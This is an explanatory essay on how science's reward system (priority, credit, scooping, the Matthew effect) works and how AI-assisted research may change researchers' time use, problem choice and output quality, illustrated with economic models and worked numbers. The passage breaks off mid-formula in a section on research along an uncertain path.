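# How AI-assisted discovery could reshape incentives, credit and careers in science

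## How science rewards researchers

The reward system of science is the set of rules by which published discoveries lead to recognition, jobs, grants and prizes. Scientists in universities and public institutes usually publish their findings rather than sell them. Other scientists then recognize the discoverers by citing their work and sometimes naming results after them. Sociologists and economists of science call this recognition credit, and committees rely heavily on it when they decide whom to hire, fund or promote. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of the research that earns credit. Its effect on scientists' incentives and careers depends on how the reward system worked before, including its existing flaws.

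### Why knowledge is hard to sell

Any number of people can use an idea at once. In 1813 Thomas Jefferson compared an idea to a flame that lights another candle without growing dimmer. *The Economic Logic of “Open Science”* (David, 2003) starts from this comparison because knowledge that can be shared this way is hard to trade. Once a result exists, society gains most if everyone can use it for free, but then nobody has much commercial reason to produce it.

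Ideas are also hard to sell, because buyers want to know what an idea is before they pay, and once they know, they already have it. Even knowing that something can be done is valuable. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996), in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*, cite an estimate that by the end of 1947 perhaps twenty-five organisations could have built a transistor, had they known it was possible. Patents partly solve this problem by giving the inventor a temporary monopoly. But a monopoly shuts out people who could have used the idea without leaving anyone worse off, and it suits basic research poorly, since the applications of a basic finding often turn up in fields its discoverer has never thought about.

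So governments and foundations pay for much basic research directly and expect open results in return. A dean can check that a biologist turns up at the laboratory and gives her lectures, but not how hard she thinks, and a project that failed through bad luck looks much like one that failed through idleness. Pay therefore has to depend on results. As David points out, a second miner who brings up a ton of coal deserves about what the first one got, but nobody would pay as much for a second paper that repeats the first one's finding, though it may help to confirm it.

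Under the priority rule, credit for a discovery goes to whoever establishes it first. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that this recognition is the only property right a scientist keeps in a discovery after publishing it. Dasgupta and David (1994) gave an economic rationale for the rule in *Toward a new economics of science*. It gives scientists a reason to work hard, because only one team can be first, and a reason to publish, because nobody can claim priority for an unpublished result.

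If scientists were paid only for being first to a discovery, their income would be a gamble. Barba Navaretti and colleagues, restating Dasgupta and David's argument, say academic pay usually insures against this by combining a fixed salary, typically for teaching, with promotions and prizes for discoveries. They also explain why science comes close to winner-take-all, with runners-up getting so little. Once the winner announces a result, outsiders often cannot tell how far behind the others were, because a team that had made no progress could copy the result and claim it had been about to publish.

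### Puzzle, recognition and money

Scientists are motivated by more than recognition. Stephan and Levin (1996) list three incentives in the traditional account: love of the puzzle, interest in priority, and money.

Scientists differ in how much they seek prizes and recognition. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a century-old problem about three-dimensional spaces, on the internet in 2002 and 2003, and later turned down both the Fields Medal and a million-dollar prize. He did think that Richard Hamilton, whose methods he had built on, deserved as much credit as he did. James Watson, by contrast, keeps a close eye on the rival he must beat and openly wants a Nobel Prize in his memoir of the search for the structure of DNA, as Merton (1968) summarises it in *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*. Money can also motivate invention. A large government prize led to the invention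 of the ship's chronometer, which let eighteenth-century navigators find their longitude.

These motives can conflict. When John Bardeen and Walter Brattain of Bell Laboratories made the first transistor in December 1947, they wanted to establish their priority with a paper in the *Physical Review*. The company wanted to understand the device better before applying for patents, and kept the discovery secret for about seven months. In *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge*, Gans, Murray and Stern (2013) analyse this as an ongoing tension between firms and scientists with a "taste for science", who want to publish even when it hurts their employer.

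Recognition also brings more recognition. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Merton drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly told her that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work. He named this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that says those who have will be given more. Before he was well known, one physicist was irritated when a famous man got the credit for something he had also worked out. After becoming famous himself, he suspected that he was getting credit for things other people had worked out.

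Recognised scientists get better facilities, which help them make further discoveries, so an early lead grows. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage. Merton also saw a use in the effect, because a famous name got a paper noticed at a time when any one chemist read only about half of one per cent of the articles in chemistry journals. If a laureate left his name off a student's paper, he protected the student's credit, but fewer people might read the paper.

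### When the private reward and the social gain diverge

The work that most helps a researcher's career is not always the work that most helps science. The biologist Peter Medawar remarked that if Watson and Crick had not found the structure of DNA, someone else would have, almost certainly Linus Pauling and almost certainly very soon. Being first won Watson and Crick lasting fame, but it gave everyone else the same structure only a little earlier. Races draw effort to important problems and get results out quickly, but this gap between fame and benefit can also draw more researchers to one problem than would maximise what science as a whole learns. Barba Navaretti and colleagues cite a model by Dasgupta and Eric Maskin in which competing teams choose projects more alike than is best for society.

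Some research work is hard to measure. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when a job consists of several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, strong rewards for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the others. A flat salary can then serve the employer better than a bonus. Papers and citations are easy to count, but the care that goes into supervising a student, or into describing a dataset so that a stranger can use it, is much harder to measure. David says that poor documentation of public databases damages the whole research system.

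The economist Benjamin Jones described the burden of knowledge in 2009. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People respond by training longer, specialising more narrowly and working in teams. Jones found that inventors' age at first invention, specialisation and teamwork had all risen over time. Under the priority rule, young scientists therefore wait longer for a first chance at credit, and then often share it with better-known co-authors. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, count the burden among the barriers that AI might in principle lower, by making it easier to navigate existing knowledge.

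### What a lost race costs

For a long time nobody knew how large the reward for being first was, because scientists who lose a race often abandon the project and leave no trace of it. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied structural biology, a field that has a record of the losers. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, mostly by growing crystals and firing X-rays at them. Journals require them to upload each structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which they usually do at about the time they submit the paper. The archive keeps the structure hidden until publication, typically two to six months later. If a second team uploads the same protein, or a very similar one, during that time, neither team can have copied the other. The team whose structure comes out first wins, and the other has been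 "scooped".

Hill and Stein counted 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 per cent of all projects. In one, teams at the University of California, Irvine, and at Leiden University were solving the same enzyme complex. Leiden collected its data seven months before Irvine, but Irvine uploaded its results a week earlier and published two months earlier. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

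That gap is fairly typical. On average, the scooped paper was nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and received 21 per cent fewer citations. It still got 44 per cent of the two papers' combined citations, whereas it would have got none if the winner took all. Most of the citation penalty came through the journals, since the gap shrank to 4 per cent among papers in the same journal. Editors and referees seem to enforce the priority rule more than readers do.

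Being scooped did modest harm to scientists' careers. Five years later, scooped scientists were about 6 per cent less likely to still be uploading structures. Their later work received 20 per cent fewer citations, with a loss of 34 per cent for novices and 16 per cent for veterans.

Reputation mattered too. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one took 65 per cent of the citations, but an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one took only 46 per cent. This is firmer evidence for the Matthew effect than Merton's interviews, because both laboratories had worked out the structure of the same protein.

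The winners were not randomly assigned, so better teams might have won more often, but Hill and Stein found little sign of this. Low-ranked teams sometimes beat high-ranked ones, and a team's observable characteristics did little to predict the outcome. It is harder to say how far the results apply to other fields. A protein structure has one right answer, so a second paper adds less than it might in economics, where two studies of the same question can differ a good deal. The penalty for finishing second may therefore be larger than elsewhere. But the archive's dates also prove that the losing team finished independently. Economists' argument for winner-take-all rewards assumes that runners-up lack this proof, so fields without such an archive may treat second place more harshly.

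Structural biologists expect being scooped to be more common and more damaging than the data suggest. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 of them, who put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27 per cent, while the archive's records suggest 3 per cent. They expected to lose 59 per cent of their citations, nearly three times the measured loss. People race according to what they fear, so the incentive to race may be much stronger than the measured penalty implies. Some scooped teams go on to improve their work. Teams scooped before uploading anything took 1.4 years longer from data collection to upload than teams scooped after uploading, and used the time to add structures and say more about what the protein does.

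### What racing does to the work

Charles Darwin complained that naming species after whoever first described them put "a premium on hasty and careless work". Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, turned the complaint into a model and tested it on the same archive. In the model a scientist who has started a project chooses how long to work on it, *m*, so as to maximise

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πθ₁ + (1 − π)θ₂]

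Here P is the project's potential, the credit a perfect job would earn, and Q(m) is the quality of the work, which rises with time but ever more slowly. The first term discounts later rewards at rate r. The bracket is the expected share of credit, where θ₁ is the share for coming first, θ₂ is the smaller share for coming second, and π is the chance of coming first. A scientist working alone on a problem stops when further gains in quality no longer justify the delay. If she has a rival, each extra week also lowers π, so she stops sooner. She stops soonest when the gap between θ₁ and θ₂ is wide, when rivals tend to start at about the same time, and when she is likely to have a rival.

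In the model, scientists also decide how much to invest in entering a project. Projects with high potential attract more investment, which brings more rivals and therefore more haste. The model therefore predicts that scientists do their lowest-quality work on the most important projects.

To test this, Hill and Stein estimated each protein's potential from what a researcher could know beforehand, such as its type, its organism and how many papers already discussed it. They judged quality by how well the finished structure fits the experimental data, using measures that the archive calculates or checks itself, so authors cannot manipulate them. Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential proteins were 4 percentage points, or 60 per cent, more likely to be in a race. Teams finished them more than two months faster, and the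 resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

The difficulty of solving important proteins does not fully explain why work on them was worse. Controlling for complexity changed little, and quality declined more steeply with a protein's promise among scientists who compete than among publicly funded "structural genomics" teams. These teams aim to cover the range of protein shapes and publish only about 20 per cent of their structures in journals, against more than 80 per cent for everyone else. If difficulty were the only cause, the decline should have been the same in both groups. In a separate survey experiment covering several sciences, Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a hypothetical project sounded. Researchers who thought it very competitive planned to work faster and run fewer quality checks.

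Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality by repeating the experiments, at about $120,000 each. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since the archive opened in 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. Structural biologists habitually redo earlier work, but in fields where researchers don't, hasty results may never be improved.

### What AI does in research in late 2026

Much of the AI help researchers get now comes from large language models (LLMs), which are systems trained on text. Castellacci and colleagues report that researchers use them to synthesise literature, draft papers, write and debug code, formulate hypotheses and design experiments. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) rate AI tools as a strong aid to design, citing AlphaFold, and a subtler one to generating questions. AlphaFold, built by Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from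 its chemical sequence. Its release is therefore a natural experiment in the field that Hill and Stein study.

The newest development is the agent, an AI model that carries out a multi-step task by itself, often alongside many copies. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of commercially available agents a topic, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major error in the part they have checked, though they estimate that a full review would take them months. Much larger groups have gone further. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about ten thousand of its agents had produced a proof that the equations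 of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force, and that the proof-checking program Lean had then checked it step by step.

Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 American and British scientists in which 46 per cent of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Anyone who runs a department, a journal or a funding programme therefore needs to start with how researchers spend their time once one stage of the work speeds up, because that shapes which problems they choose. They can then test their predictions against publication records and the release of AlphaFold. Next, they have to decide who gets credit for a result made with AI, how to judge papers, grants and people when text is easy to produce, and who may use frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time. The longest-lasting choices are how to train and hire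 newcomers, and how scientists divide between universities and companies.

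## Working out where researchers' time goes when AI speeds up one stage

Suppose an AI tool halves the time a biologist spends drafting papers. She could use the hours saved to run the control experiment she has been putting off, or to start another project. Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, argue that tools like this push her towards the new project. They assume that the AI works as well as its enthusiasts hope, so their argument does not depend on AI errors.

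The argument is based on an idea from ecology. Researchers move between projects much as foraging animals move between patches of food. In 1976 Eric Charnov worked out that an animal should leave a patch once the patch yields less food per minute than the animal gets on average across the whole habitat, including travel time. If travel gets quicker, the animal should leave each patch sooner, with more food still in it.

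### One researcher, many projects

In the model, a researcher starts a project without knowing how good it is. She spends a fixed time *s* on discovery, which covers forming a hypothesis, running first experiments and looking at preliminary data. She then learns *v*, the most the project could contribute to science. She can drop the project and get nothing for it, or develop it for a further time *t* = *a* + *b*. The time *a* goes to work every paper requires, such as making figures, typesetting and filling in submission forms. The time *b* is what she chooses to spend on improvements such as follow-up experiments, deeper statistics and better prose.

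If she develops the project, she earns *v*·*u*(*t*), where *u*(*t*) is the share of the project's value that she has realised. This share is zero until she has put in the required time *a*. It then rises towards 1 at a slowing rate, because she usually learns more from the first robustness check than from the tenth.

Her long-run rate of return, λ, is the average value she produces per unit of time over many projects, including the time she spends on projects she drops. It is also her opportunity cost of time, so another week of polishing is worthwhile only if it adds more value than she would produce by spending that week on other projects. For each project, she therefore chooses the *t* that maximizes *v*·*u*(*t*) − λ·*t*, and drops the project if even that maximum is below zero. As a result, she abandons projects below a threshold value and develops the more valuable ones more thoroughly.

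One condition determines λ:

λ·*s* = E[max(0, *v*·*u*(*t*) − λ·*t*)]

E is the average over all the projects she might discover. The left side is the time a round of discovery takes her, valued at λ. The right side is what a discovery is worth on average, after subtracting the value of the time it takes to develop. If the right side were bigger, λ would be too low. Only one value of λ makes the two sides equal.

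Duede and colleagues then model AI speeding up one part of the work at a time. All three changes raise λ because the researcher gets more done per month, but they affect her choices differently.

If AI shortens discovery, a researcher can find a new project faster, so she becomes pickier and publishes a smaller share of her projects. She also develops the ones she keeps less thoroughly, because she now gains more from moving on to the next one.

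If AI reduces the work required to publish, the researcher again develops each paper less thoroughly. But a mediocre project now takes less work to publish, and Duede and colleagues prove that this outweighs the rise in λ, so she publishes a larger share of what she finds.

If AI speeds up the optional refinement, each hour of it improves a paper more than before. This gain always exceeds the rise in λ, so she develops her papers more thoroughly. She also publishes more of them if each extra per cent of refining time brings a steadily smaller percentage gain in *u*, as seems likely for most work.

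### The same choices with numbers

The model predicts the direction of changes but not their size. The numbers below are invented for illustration and do not come from Duede and colleagues. Discovery takes two months (*s* = 2), the required work takes one (*a* = 1), and refinement follows *u* = 1 − e^(−*b*). A project's value, *v*, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The researcher stops refining when the gain from another month, *v*·e^(−*b*), has fallen to λ, so she refines for *b* = ln(*v*/λ) months and realises a share 1 − λ/*v* of the project's value. Putting this into the condition above gives λ ≈ 0.097.

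| | λ | Share of projects published | Development of the best project | Papers a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.097 | 69.5% | 0.90 | 2.1 |
| Discovery takes half as long | 0.132 | 58.5% | 0.87 | 2.8 |
| Required work takes half as long | 0.107 | 74.9% | 0.89 | 2.5 |
| Refinement goes twice as fast | 0.118 | 73.5% | 0.94 | 2.5 |

The loss of thoroughness looks small for the best project but is larger for ordinary ones. When discovery takes half as long, a project worth 0.5 reaches 0.74 of its full value instead of 0.81. When refinement goes twice as fast, the researcher spends 1.4 months of optional work on her best project instead of 2.3, and still finishes it more thoroughly.

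Now suppose that AI halves the time needed for discovery and the required work, and also doubles the speed of refinement. This is the same as making every month twice as long, so the researcher makes the same choices as before. She still publishes 69.5 per cent of her projects and develops the best to 0.90, but her output doubles from 2.1 to 4.2 papers a year. Duede and colleagues conclude that LLMs push researchers "to do more, less well", but in their model quality falls because AI speeds up discovery or write-up more than refinement. If AI became as good at follow-up analysis as it is at drafting, much of the problem would go away.

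### Errors, equipment and institutions

Three assumptions matter most: AI adds no errors, time is the only thing that limits a researcher, and institutions stay as they are.

AI makes errors, and checking for them takes up some of the time it saves. But much of this checking is optional, like the rest of *b*, because a referee usually cannot tell whether the author traced every line of the AI-written code. A rise in λ therefore gives the researcher a reason to check less when she has more to check. Hill and Stein found that structural biologists cut corners when they had rivals. A higher opportunity cost of time could have the same effect on a researcher without rivals.

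The main result can reverse if time is not the only scarce input. Duede and colleagues say that other inputs, such as materials, could be added to the model, but they leave them out. Suppose the researcher in the example can start a new project only when she gets time on a shared instrument, about once every four months. She starts projects at about that rate without AI, so at first the limit doesn't affect her. When AI halves her discovery time, she can't use the month she saves to start another project, so she spends it on the projects she already has. She now publishes 86 per cent of them instead of 58, and develops the best to 0.96 of its value instead of 0.87. Where equipment is scarcer than time, it is reasonable to hope that AI will let scientists finish their work properly.

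Institutions can also respond. If a journal requires more before publication, such as code that runs and data that a stranger can use, *a* goes up, and researchers have to spend time meeting the requirements. In the model, they then publish a smaller share of their projects and develop each one more thoroughly, whereas faster write-up has the opposite effect. Promotion committees that count papers also discourage thorough development, because a paper earns nearly all its credit as soon as it is publishable. Duede and colleagues expect researchers to change their habits faster than institutions change their rules, and journals in some fields already report a rapid rise in submissions.

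### Stages that AI does not speed up

Duede and colleagues put a lot into the discovery phase. AI may produce a hypothesis in minutes and do nothing for the experiment that tests it. Agrawal and colleagues separate these stages. In their model,

scientific productivity = α × β × γ × δ

where α is a team's productivity in generating questions, β in generating ideas, γ in designing candidate solutions and δ in testing them. Their running example is a team looking for a small molecule that binds to a malfunctioning protein. The question is why no known molecule does so. An idea narrows the search to a set of molecules, design picks out particular candidates, and a test measures whether they bind. Agrawal and colleagues expect AI to help most where there is plenty of data to learn from, and least where data are thin and the scientist has to rely on judgement.

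Because the four terms multiply, a team that is bad at testing gets little out of good ideas. But the formula is too optimistic for most laboratories, because it implies that a team that doubles its questions also doubles its scientific output, however slow its tests are. In a laboratory with one overbooked microscope, more questions would just lengthen the queue. The "weak links" approach, which Agrawal and colleagues take from the economist Chad Jones, is a better guide to this case. (It is unrelated to Benjamin Jones's burden of knowledge model.) Chad Jones estimates that even infinitely good automation of all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, would raise output by only half.

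The arithmetic behind that figure is simple. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*)

With *f* at one third and *k* infinite, this comes to 1.5. To apply the formula to research, we need to know how scientists divide their time. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions with Claude and compared them with SciNet, an open dataset of research tasks. According to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, writing and communication take up 16.0 per cent of research time in SciNet, data analysis 27.6 per cent and data gathering 28.6 per cent.

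If AI made writing instantaneous, research would go about 19 per cent faster, and if it made analysis instantaneous too, 77 per cent faster. If it made everything except data gathering instantaneous, research would go at most three and a half times faster. These are averages across all of science. In Anthropic's scenarios for statistics and computer science, which need little physical work, output doubles with current AI and grows to 15 or 16 times its present level if AI takes over every non-physical stage. Anthropic says these scenarios follow from its assumptions and are not forecasts.

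AI can also relieve a slow stage without speeding it up, by sending it better candidates. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz at Stanford looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis. Peltz chose two drugs based on decades of expertise, and Google's Co-Scientist agent chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of the agent's blocked the scarring. The tests themselves were no faster. Five drugs are a very small sample, and the account comes from the company that built the tool.

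In a further model, Agrawal and colleagues separate scientists who are expert with AI from ordinary ones, and find that each improvement in the technology raises productivity more when a larger share of scientists are experts. Two departments with the same AI subscriptions may therefore get quite different results. They also assume that human judgement will stay indispensable for about ten years. That already looks doubtful in mathematics, at least for finding proofs, and the slow stage there may turn out to be people understanding what AI has proved. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind expects "proof indigestion", with AI producing breakthroughs faster than mathematicians can review them.

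### What scientists say they do with the time

The survey of 637 American and British scientists that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite comes from *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026). The research team is mostly from Google and Google DeepMind, with co-authors at MIT FutureTech and several universities. *AI in Science* combines the survey with 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini model and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models such as AlphaFold.

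Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day, and those who saved time put the saving at nearly seven hours a week on average. This figure deserves some scepticism because Google sells the product, the savings are self-reported, and, as Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, the scientists came from online panels that may include too many heavy AI users. It also looks large next to SciNet's estimate that researchers spend 63.4 per cent of their time on teaching, reviewing and other work that is not research. That leaves about eighteen hours for research in a fifty-hour week, and seven hours would be more than a third of them. A survey can't show whether the respondents do more research than the average scientist, save time on their other duties, or overestimate their savings.

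Even if the total is too high, how scientists use the saved time is informative. Codreanu and colleagues found that they put most of it back into research. According to Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the survey, just under 30 per cent of the saved time went to producing more, about 20 per cent to running experiments and collecting data, and about 20 per cent to harder questions. More than four in five respondents thought that their own or their laboratory's output had risen over the past three years.

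This partly fits Duede and colleagues' model. Producing more was the largest use of the time, as a rising opportunity cost would suggest. But "more" could mean more papers or fuller ones. The model's central prediction is that researchers will finish their papers less thoroughly, and nobody asked about that. The fifth that went to harder questions is some evidence against the most pessimistic reading.

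The survey gives clearer evidence about bottlenecks. About 44 per cent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, towards stages such as experiments and data collection. Physical experiments and data collection were named as the main bottleneck by 24 per cent of the scientists, and by 30 per cent of those in the physical sciences and engineering. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41 per cent and shrunk for about 25 per cent. Sina gives the hypothetical example of a laboratory that has ten promising candidates a month and can test eight. If AI raises the candidates to a hundred and the tests to ten, the laboratory learns 25 per cent more and has ninety candidates left over.

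The multiplying formula leaves out this queue, and it should not exist in Duede and colleagues' model either, since researchers there never have to wait to test anything. But a backlog does not prove that science is losing much. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, asked Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, how good the waiting hypotheses were. Codreanu said the team had not looked at their quality, but he suspected that many were worth considering. If most turned out to be weak, science would lose little beyond the effort of sorting them.

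Checking AI output takes up a good part of the time AI saves. Of the scientists who saved time, 89 per cent spent more than a tenth of it on checking, and those in health and the life sciences spent the largest share. A mathematician can often have a computer check a proof, but a biologist with a predicted protein function has to make the protein and test it in a living system. Gamble notes that in such fields checking the model's output is the experiment, so dealing with errors and waiting for the laboratory are the same problem. The assumption that AI makes no mistakes is therefore close to true where a computer can do the checking, but badly wrong where checking requires laboratory work.

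About half of the scientists also said AI encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work, although more than 60 per cent said AI had broadened their research or made it more ambitious. Fewer than 30 per cent said AI had made them more willing to take on risky, unexplored topics. Codreanu's explanation is that AI helps a field connect ideas from different disciplines, while individual researchers are drawn to projects that AI makes easy.

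Neither model includes safe and risky projects, but the opportunity cost of time suggests why AI could drive researchers away from risky work. Suppose AI speeds up work on well-studied questions with plenty of data but does nothing for a risky project that needs two years of fieldwork. The risky project is no harder than before, but a researcher who chooses it now gives up more, because she could have finished more safe projects in those two years.

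### Finding the accelerated stage in your own field

How selective a field should be about what it publishes depends on which stage of research AI speeds up. Duede and colleagues suggest that in some technical fields LLMs mainly help researchers find the best projects quickly, while in subjects that rely on fieldwork they mostly speed up analysis and writing. The first kind of field should become more selective, and the second less selective.

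Usage records from AI companies give a rough first answer. In Anthropic's data, writing made up 32.0 per cent of sessions with Claude, twice its share of research time, and data analysis made up 33.7 per cent. Data gathering made up only 11.5 per cent, well under half its share of research time. Sina reports that quantitative analysis and modelling made up about 42 per cent of scientific work with Gemini. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who use OpenAI's ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. Each company's data cover its own customers, but in all three cases scientists mostly use AI to work on text and data that already exist. So for now, the effects of faster write-up are probably the ones to watch for in most fields.

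A head of department can look up her subfield in SciNet, which is free and covers 318 subfields. It estimates how long researchers spend on each task, and she can compare those estimates with what her staff use AI for. A task that takes up a quarter of everyone's research time and that nobody uses AI for is a likely bottleneck. Heavy use of AI on a task does not prove that it saves time. The estimates come from a language model, and although SciNet's makers checked them against published papers and laboratory protocols, she should ask a few colleagues whether they look right.

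Her department's own records are better evidence. They can show the dates of a project's ethics approval, instrument booking, last day of data collection and first submission. Hill and Stein could measure haste in structural biology because the Protein Data Bank keeps dates like these, but most departments would have to collect them. If AI is speeding up discovery, the number of projects should rise and the share that reach a journal should fall. If it is speeding up write-up, papers should follow data collection more quickly, and researchers should start writing up old datasets. If testing is the bottleneck, waiting lists for instruments will lengthen while submissions hardly increase.

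Thoroughness is harder to judge. A department could give a few outside experts a mix of papers from before and after its researchers started using AI, with the dates removed, and ask what important follow-up work each paper is missing. Counting robustness checks wouldn't work, because AI makes it easy to add checks that nobody needed.

Self-reports of hours saved are the weakest evidence. A department that cannot afford AI subscriptions for everyone at once can get better evidence at little cost by drawing lots for who gets them first and comparing the two groups a year later. Anthropic is running a larger experiment of this kind, giving randomly chosen quantitative social scientists access to its coding agent, Claude Code. So far it has published only the opening survey of 1,260 researchers.

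Funders should find out whether their researchers are short of time or of equipment before they pay for more AI. Where researchers already queue for the laboratory, more AI subscriptions will mostly make the queue longer. Google DeepMind, which has an interest in people testing its agents' ideas, recommends that public laboratories rent bench space and instrument time to researchers with hypotheses to test, and points to $100 million that the US National Science Foundation has put towards a network of shared facilities. Where researchers are short of time and AI is speeding up the writing, funding new projects will tend to produce more half-finished papers. A funder could set some of that money aside for follow-up experiments on results its researchers already have, which would give them more reason to refine those results instead of starting something new.

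## Predicting which problems researchers choose

The researcher in Duede and colleagues' model comes across projects at random and has no rivals. Real scientists choose their problems, and a good choice depends on what others are working on. The most important problem in a field may be a poor choice for the tenth laboratory to take it up. The priority rule therefore affects how scientists divide themselves among problems as well as how fast they work, and AI changes the chances of success on some problems more than on others.

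### How a race spreads scientists out

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a community of chemists who all want to find the structure of one very important molecule. X-ray crystallography gives each chemist a better chance than guessing with tinker-toy models. If every chemist picks the better method, they all use X-rays, and nobody is building models if the X-ray work fails.

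Kitcher worked out how the chemists should divide up. Suppose that *n* chemists using a method find the structure with probability

*p* × (1 − e^(−*kn*))

where *p* is the method's promise if effort were unlimited and *k* is how quickly it responds to extra people. If at most one of the two methods can work, the best number to put on X-rays, out of *N* chemists, is

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

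With 20 chemists, *k* = 0.2, and a promise of 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for models (illustrative numbers), the community has its highest chance of success, 78.5 per cent, when twelve chemists use X-rays and eight build models. If all twenty use X-rays, the chance is 58.9 per cent. Splitting makes less sense in a small community, or where a method achieves little until enough people work on it.

Sometimes a stubborn minority keeps working on an unpopular theory. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move continents, but the geologist Alexander du Toit went on developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks it was better for geology that a few people kept working on it.

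A community can't rely on stubbornness, though, and competition for credit gives researchers another reason to take the less popular route. The more chemists use X-rays, the smaller each one's chance of being first, until an ambitious chemist has a better chance with models. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens defends the priority rule on these grounds, as a way to allocate effort among research programmes. The same reasoning applies to a choice between problems.

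### Four laboratories and two problems

In this invented example, four laboratories choose between problem A, worth 10 to science, and problem B, worth 6. Each laboratory has a 0.5 chance of solving the problem it picks. Laboratories on the same problem are equally likely to be first, so they have the same expected credit.

| Laboratories on A and B | Total value without AI | Total value when AI raises success on A to 0.9 |
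|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 9.38 | 10.00 |
| 3 and 1 | 11.75 | 12.99 |
| 2 and 2 | 12.00 | 14.40 |
| 1 and 3 | 10.25 | 14.25 |

Without AI, the laboratories settle with three on A and one on B. Each laboratory on A expects 2.92 in credit and would get 2.25 by switching to B. The one on B expects 3.00 and would get 2.34 by switching to A. Competition for credit achieves nine-tenths of the possible improvement over having everyone on A.

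It misses the best split because a laboratory joining A takes part of its credit from the laboratories already there. The third laboratory on A expects 2.92 in credit but adds only 1.25 to the total. It would add 1.50 on B, so crowding reduces the total by 0.25.

Now suppose that A has plenty of data and B has little, so AI raises the chance of success on A to 0.9 and does nothing for B. Agrawal and colleagues draw a similar contrast between data-rich biology and physics, where unexplained anomalies are rare. Two laboratories will now almost certainly solve A between them. The third adds just 0.09 in expected value but still collects a third of the credit, 3.33, so it stays on A. The loss from crowding grows from 0.25 to 1.41.

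AI still leaves science better off, raising the total from 11.75 to 12.99. If the laboratories had split two and two, the total would have risen from 12.00 to 14.40, so crowding wastes about half of what AI could have added. With other numbers too, a higher success rate on a problem never reduces the credit a laboratory can expect from working on it, but it does reduce the number of laboratories needed.

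The size of the loss depends on the numbers, and the four laboratories know how many rivals they have and what everyone's chances are. Real scientists often don't, as Hill and Stein's survey of structural biologists showed. *Division of Cognitive Labor* summarises Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon's finding that slightly weakening two key assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models produces qualitatively different behaviour. Weisberg and Muldoon doubt that either model shows that the priority rule produces the best division of labour. The philosopher Felipe Romero objects in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) that Strevens's defence assumes that findings replicate. If the first answer may be wrong, the "wasted" third laboratory on A is useful for checking it, though the priority rule gives that laboratory little reason to publish the check.

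### Research along an uncertain path

The example treats problems as separate, but solving one often makes its neighbours easier. Carnehl and Schneider (2025) build their model on this in *A Quest for Knowledge*. They place all possible questions along a line and let the answers wander up and down at random, so that nearby questions tend to have similar answers. For example, a drug's effect at 30 mg is probably close to its effect at 28 mg.

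Each known answer allows a guess about the questions around it. At a distance *d* beyond the last known answer, the variance of the best guess is *d*. Between two known answers a distance *X* apart, it is *d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*, which is zero at both ends and largest in the middle. People act on a guess only when its variance is below a threshold *q*, and the less certain the guess, the less they gain from acting on it. From this it follows that finding an answer *d* beyond the frontier is worth

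*V*(*d*) = *d* − *d*²/6*q*

for distances up to 4*q*. The first term counts the questions that now lie between two known answers, and the second subtracts the uncertainty that remains about them. The best distance is 3*q*. A closer question teaches people too little, and a more distant one leaves a gap in which guesses are too vague to use.

The researcher also chooses how hard to look. She searches a range of possible answers, and succeeds only if the true one falls inside it. To succeed with probability ρ costs her

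η × (erf⁻¹(ρ))² × variance

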